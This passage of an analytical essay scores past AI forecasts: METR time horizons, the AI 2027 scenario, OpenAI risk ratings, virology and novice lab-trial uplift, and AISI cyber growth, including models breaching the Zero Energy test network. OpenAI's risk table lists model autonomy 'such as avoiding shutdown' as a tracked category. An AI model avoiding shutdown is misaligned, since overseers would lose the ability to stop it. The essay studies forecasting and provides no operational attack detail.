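The three errors overlap, however. Once the horizon rises above the trend line, the next model starts from that higher level, so GPT-5's error includes all of o3's, and Claude Opus 4.5's includes all of GPT-5's. We can remove the overlap by measuring how much the growth from each model to the next exceeded the trend's prediction. The excess was 0.77 doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, 0.28 from o3 to GPT-5, and 0.05 from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5. A t-test on these three values gives a P value of 0.22.

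Most of the excess therefore came in the first 51 days. That step also depends heavily on one measurement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes, whose interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106 minutes would raise the projections to 126, 184 and 265 minutes, not far from the measured 121, 214 and 320. The starting value is unlikely to be that far off, because the same tasks would have distorted the other models' horizons too, but any error in it would shift all three projections.

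Even if measured perfectly, these models would not be independent cases, because a common shock in 2025 would put all of them above the old trend line. For a test of bias in the trend, the year is close to one case, and the AI Digest survey covers the same year.

Later results make it hard to attribute the excess to noise. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, when the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet implied a horizon of 3.2 hours. METR estimates the model's horizon at about 12 hours on all its tasks and just over 7 hours on the private ones alone. Growth was faster than the long-run trend. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so it may be impossible to measure the next large forecast errors.

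Whether this miss counts as bias depends on what Kwa and colleagues could have known. They had noticed that o3 was above the long-run line (P = 0.006), and they reported a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024. Projections at that rate fall within all four intervals on the new tasks. The direction of the miss was therefore at least partly predictable, so the error was at least partly systematic by definition.

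METR reported low confidence in the 2024–2025 trend, which was based on only seven frontier models. A long fitting period gives a stable slope that is slow to reflect changes in growth, while a short one reflects them sooner but is more affected by noise. Anyone who now scores "METR's trend" has to specify whether they mean the long-run trend or the 2024–2025 one, and should have done so before seeing the results.

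Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the long-run trend to AI that can do one-month tasks, with a central estimate of mid-2029 and an 80% interval about two years wide. They say this interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, which comes from possible future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work. If the actual date falls outside the interval, that will show that the naive extrapolation's interval was too narrow, as they said it was.

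### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, errs in the other direction. This detailed scenario has AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027, and it gives numerical predictions for many of its dates. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first nine months with what happened. It estimates a pace of progress for each quantity, where 1 means progress as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

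Progress was slower than the scenario predicted, but the estimated pace depends on how the predictions are aggregated. Averaging by category puts progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

Seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 to produce an overall mean of 0.75. If the predictions were instead grouped into five equally weighted categories, with computing power at 1 and the other four at 0.53, the mean would be 0.63, which is within the published range. The same results can therefore give 0.63 or 0.75, depending on whether computing power makes up one-fifth of the average or seven-fifteenths.

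AI Futures Project prefers the categories because it considers computing power less central to the pace of AI progress than capabilities are. A separate argument for the categories is statistical. The errors in several forecasts of computing power are probably highly correlated, and at a correlation of 0.8, seven forecasts provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. This correlation affects the precision of the average, whereas the project's argument concerns what the average should measure. Even after grouping, the categories aren't independent, because they all describe the same nine months.

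The same outcome can receive different grades depending on which forecast it is compared with. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the scenario's underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published on a graph that contained a mistake. The same AI models were also well ahead of METR's long-run trend. All three comparisons use the same year's results, so a fast or slow year cannot explain why the grades differ; the difference comes from the forecasts.

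In August 2026 AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and estimated that real progress was at roughly 70% to 90% of its pace. The increase from the earlier 58–66% doesn't show that progress sped up, because the two gradings used different predictions. For the new grading, AI Futures Project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one for SWE-bench Verified that was far off, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also left out a forecast about the leading Chinese company's computing power, for lack of data, and split one prediction about AI's effect on research into two. Some of these changes probably raised the average and others lowered it.

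Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, uses the new grade in his forecast. AI that can replace a company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. He finds it encouraging that three other methods, which extrapolate from time horizons, revenue and the speed-up of coding, give similar dates. But all three depend on parameters he guessed, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views. Like two forecasts of Cybench, these methods can't be counted as independent cases.

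### What a ratio of paces can test

Ratios put revenue, benchmarks and computing power on one scale and show whether a scenario is running early or late. Every published average for *AI 2027* is below 1, so the direction of the overall deviation does not depend on the counting method, but its size does. Some of the individual ratios are also fragile.

One weakness of measuring actual progress as a share of predicted progress is that small score differences can change the ratio a lot when the predicted gain is small. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points out of a predicted 13, or 19%. A score two points higher would have raised the ratio to 35%, while the forecast error would have changed only from −10.5 to −8.5 points.

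A ratio can also make an error in the starting level look like slow growth. *AI 2027* included estimates of how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies. After publication, a randomised trial by METR found that early-2025 tools had slowed experienced programmers down, and the forecasters lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speedup. Their estimate for late 2025 is about the same as their original estimate for early 2025, so there appears to have been no progress when measured against the original figure. In a reply to readers, AI Futures Project (2026) says that there was significant progress over the year and that the grading is therefore arguably too harsh.

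Simple averages of ratios are also biased upwards. If one quantity moves at half the predicted pace and another at double, the mean ratio is 1.25, although the two errors are proportionally equal and opposite. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives a ratio of 1.

A scenario's timeline can differ from its authors' expectations, so progress slower than the scenario is not by itself evidence of a biased forecaster. *AI 2027* describes a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication, but Eli Lifland, one of its authors, had a median date of 2030. If progress runs at a constant fraction of the scenario's speed, his median implies a pace of between 34% and 40%. A measured pace of 65% would then mean that AI progressed more slowly than in the scenario but faster than Lifland expected. The assumption of a constant pace is crude, since he may have expected early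 progress on schedule and obstacles later.

The same problem limits what the qualitative predictions can show. In their February grading, the authors judged most of these predictions to be on pace. Some were easy, and the authors admit that one had already come true when they published. Others failed. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors later estimated the gap between the top American companies at two months or less. By August 2026 they also considered the scenario's account of a Chinese national AI push in mid-2026 more of a miss. Without a probability for each prediction, an analyst cannot say how many failures to expect from a well-calibrated forecaster.

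When a scenario predicts accelerating growth, the pace measured early on provides little evidence about its later forecasts. The central *AI 2027* curve matched observed progress at the end of 2025, but it reaches an 80% time horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. METR's published figure on 8 May 2026 was 3.1 hours. To reach 120 hours by 31 December, the horizon would have to double every 45 days, about twice as fast as METR's estimate for the period since 2024.

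## Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities are harder to score than forecasts of benchmark results, because people disagree about what would show that a capability has arrived. The evidence could be a developer's announcement, a test score or an experiment with human volunteers. For biological weapons, whether forecasters expected too much or too little depends on which of the three is used.

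### OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest survey relied on announcements. It asked whether OpenAI would report a higher risk level, before safety measures, in each of four areas by the end of 2025:

| Area | Change in risk level | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
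| Model autonomy, such as avoiding shutdown | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void (OpenAI removed the category) |

If the questions were independent, three yeses had a probability of 12%, so that result is only weak evidence of bias. Three noes, the most extreme result in the other direction, had a probability of 9.8%, so nothing OpenAI announced could have produced a significant result at the 5% level.

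Correlation between the outcomes weakens the evidence further. Better reasoning can push a model over several thresholds at once, and a single company decides all the ratings. Suppose each rating rises when an underlying quantity passes a threshold, and the three quantities are normally distributed with a pairwise correlation of 0.5. The chance that all three ratings rise is then about 22%. With perfect correlation it is 30%, which is the chance of the least likely increase, because the other two ratings rise whenever that one does.

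The yes on the CBRN question was the least expected and is also the most doubtful. OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, and the new one tracks biological and chemical capabilities but not nuclear or radiological ones. In May, Binksmith and colleagues said they would therefore resolve the question as ambiguous. When Epoch AI published the final results in collaboration with the organisers, it counted the question as a yes and said that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old definition. If the question had stayed ambiguous, the result would have been two yeses out of two, which had a 39% chance.

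Forecasters elsewhere seem to have doubted that the answer would be yes. Metaculus lists the same question as *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), and nine forecasters there put the probability at 40% in July 2025. A year later, Metaculus showed 10%, and the question was still unresolved.

### Developers' classifications as outcomes

All four questions were about what OpenAI would report, so respondents had to predict the company's behaviour as well as its models' abilities. Epoch AI found that some respondents had expected OpenAI to underreport increases in risk. If that expectation lowered their forecasts, part of the error came from misjudging corporate incentives rather than AI progress.

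OpenAI also made a forecast in its safety report on Deep Research, a system that carries out research online. It judged its models to be close to helping novices create known biological threats and expected models to cross that threshold soon. In April 2025 it decided that o3 and o4-mini had not reached the threshold. It later gave a high biological rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, this rating means OpenAI sees a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices, so the forecast came true only by OpenAI's own judgment.

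A developer can reasonably announce a high risk level before anyone has demonstrated the capability. Suppose a company considers missing a real danger four times as bad as restricting a harmless model. It should then restrict a model once the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so it could raise the rating while still thinking the model is probably harmless. A forecaster can therefore give the capability a 30% chance and the announcement a 70% chance without contradiction.

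Outsiders also have difficulty checking these decisions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that developers often reveal little about their evaluations. It adds that existing evaluations arguably fail to measure the physical obstacles to making a weapon.

### The virology test

A test score depends less on a developer's judgement. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and that o3 scored 43.8%.

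Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters on when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most expected this after 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The typical forecast was therefore more than five years too late.

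The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI reached the threshold of matching the top team.

Part of the error may come from misjudging human performance rather than AI progress. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers measured the human baseline only after seeing the forecasts, so forecasters had to guess both how well the best team would do and how fast AI would improve.

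The result also covers only one of the study's thirteen capability scenarios, though the Forecasting Research Institute considers one other capability likely to have been reached. Most experts expected the capabilities between 2030 and 2040, so by 2025 only forecasts that were too late could have been proved wrong. If a calibrated forecaster had given each of the thirteen a 5% chance of arriving within a year, and they were independent, at least one would arrive about half the time and two or more about 14% of the time. An error of more than five years on one capability is large, but it does not show that the other twelve forecasts were too late.

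### The laboratory trial of novices

To measure directly whether AI helps people do laboratory work, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked for eight weeks, without protocols or human guidance, on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence.

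The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected forecasts of this result from 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also includes the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

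| Source of forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Trial's planning assumptions | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The error for the group with language models was −21.8 points, so this time forecasters expected too much from AI. Chance in the choice of participants cannot explain this error, because if the true success rate had been the forecast 27%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes only about once in a million trials. The internet-only forecast of 12% is easier to defend, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

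The evidence about how much AI helped is much weaker. The median forecasts imply that language models would multiply the success rate by about 2.25. The trial's estimate of this multiplier was 0.79, but because there were so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2.25. The trial therefore refutes the forecast success rate but not the forecast benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

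Other measures from the trial favour the language models. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). A larger share of the group with language models reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis added after the trial combined all the tasks and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with language models, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also found cell culture much easier for novices than they had anticipated, so at least one of their errors went in the opposite direction from the main result.

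The trial does not prove OpenAI's high rating wrong. It did not include GPT-5.2, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. For computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) concludes that language models can enable people with limited training in biology to perform at or above expert level.

### How the choice of outcome changes the sign

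The three biological forecasts come from different groups of people, but all concern models available in 2025:

| Outcome | Median forecast | Result | Progress compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports high CBRN risk by the end of 2025 | 30% chance | Yes, though disputed | Faster |
| AI matches the best of five virology teams | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Faster |
| Novices with language models complete the core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Slower |

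Epoch AI used OpenAI's rating to conclude that survey respondents had underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. The trial measured that help more directly, and its forecasters had expected novices to succeed more often than they did. Both findings can be right, because a model can answer questions about a procedure correctly without enabling a beginner to carry it out. But an analyst who pools them as forecasts of "biological risk" could find a bias in either direction, depending on the mix of outcomes.

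A correction based on the virology test would also have failed on the trial. It would have raised the 27% forecast, which was already more than five times the actual result.

The forecasters adjusted their forecasts after learning the trial's results. Their median forecast for the language-model group's success rate in a repeat of the trial is now 7% for 2026, rising to 11% for 2030. Half of the individual forecasts for 2026 lie between 6% and 7.5%, but a repeat of the same size could not distinguish between them. With 77 participants, the observed rate would fall within that range only if exactly five succeeded, which would happen about 18% of the time even if the true rate were 7%.

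### Successive estimates of cyber progress

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has repeatedly estimated how fast AI systems are improving at hacking. Like METR, it measures time horizons, but on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said the horizon was doubling roughly every eight months.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* dates the eight-month estimate to November 2025. By February 2026, AISI had shortened it to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

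AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction, but anyone who uses it to plan defences is treating it as one. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. That length would grow to 45 minutes in a year if it doubled every eight months, and to 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

Both estimates turned out too slow, but they count as little more than one independent case. Both were fitted to the same series, and their errors largely reflect the rapid progress that followed the arrival of reasoning models.

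The choice of starting date may also explain part of the revision. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

Nobody can tell how far the latest models are above the trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI limited the text that models could process on each task. AISI's estimate for earlier models is fairly stable, since leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But that range describes the fit to past models, so it is little help in predicting how far the next one might depart from the trend.

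### A prediction about AISI's hardest test

AISI also predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, its simulated company network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI spent five months building the network, which has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The prediction had failed by 1 December 2026, when AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had broken in.

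GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The 12 successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve this test reliably, but they count as only one outcome when testing AISI's forecasting. Engadget gives no probability for the prediction. If AISI was 90% sure, it should expect about one in ten such predictions to be wrong.

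The network was also easier to attack than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and no human defenders were watching. The test conditions may therefore account for some of the forecast error. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers the results a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

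There may also be a selection effect, because a failed prediction about a famous test makes the news. If Zero Energy had held until the end of the year, few people would have heard that AISI was right.

The cyber record is nevertheless more consistent than the biological one. The AI Digest survey's Cybench forecast, AISI's two growth estimates and its Zero Energy prediction were all wrong in the same direction. But they cover only about two years of progress, so a surge in hacking ability over that time could explain all of these errors.

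### When leaning early is rational

All these comparisons assume that a good forecast's errors average to zero. But as Keane and Runkle pointed out, rational forecasters can produce biased forecasts when errors in one direction are worse for them than errors in the other. For example, a health agency that underestimates a danger may be unprepared for an attack, while one that overestimates it wastes money on precautions.

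Suppose each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast costs U, and each point by which it falls short costs V. The forecast with the lowest expected cost is a quantile of the forecaster's probability distribution:

best quantile = U / (U + V)

If overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful, the best forecast is the median. If an underestimate is four times as harmful as an overestimate of the same size, the best forecast is the 80th percentile. For normally distributed outcomes with a standard deviation of 12 points, that is about 10 points above the median, so the average error (outcome minus forecast) is about −10 points. A forecaster who predicts dates would lean towards early ones for the same reason.

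Guler, Ng and Xiao, in *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Aysmmetric Loss Functions*, estimate the cost ratio from past forecasts. They adapt the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression so that it fits a chosen quantile of the outcomes instead of their average:

quantile τ of the outcome = a(τ) + b(τ) × forecast

If the forecaster always reports the 80th percentile and is otherwise calibrated, the line for τ = 0.8 has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. An analyst can therefore find the value of τ whose line comes closest to this. The implied loss ratio, U/V, is τ/(1 − τ). If no value of τ fits, unequal losses of this form cannot explain the errors.

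Guler and colleagues found that the Federal Reserve, in its forecasts, treated overpredicting growth as about 1.5 times as bad as underpredicting it. A computer manufacturer treated underpredicting sales as about four times as bad as overpredicting them.

AI forecasts provide too few outcomes for this. If the slope is already known to be 1 and the intercept 0, τ is just the share of outcomes that fall below their forecasts. For the AI Digest survey's six numerical questions about progress, that share was one in six, as if overestimating progress were five times as costly as underestimating it. The exact 95% interval, which assumes independent outcomes, runs from overestimates being more than 200 times as costly to underestimates being 1.8 times as costly. (The respondents had been asked for medians, so they had no reason to lean either way.)

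Even this simplified test would need 20 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a cost ratio of four from equal costs, and about 200 for a ratio of 1.5. Estimating the slope as well would require more outcomes.

More data would not always distinguish bias from a deliberate lean toward the less serious error. If outcomes are equally uncertain on every question, a constant bias of 10 points produces the same forecasts as a deliberate lean of 10 points, and some value of τ will fit both. The forecasts differ only when uncertainty varies. Doubling the standard deviation from 12 to 24 points should double a deliberate lean from 10 to 20 points but leave a constant bias unchanged. An analyst could also ask forecasters for their medians separately from the numbers they would use for planning.

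Fear of missing a danger cannot explain the errors on the virology test or in cybersecurity, because it would have led forecasters to expect these capabilities too early, and they expected them too late. It is a better explanation for the laboratory trial, where forecasters expected AI to help more than it did. But the virologists also overestimated how well the internet-only group would do, by about 23 points, and that group did not use AI. Much of their error may therefore come from misjudging how hard the work is for beginners.
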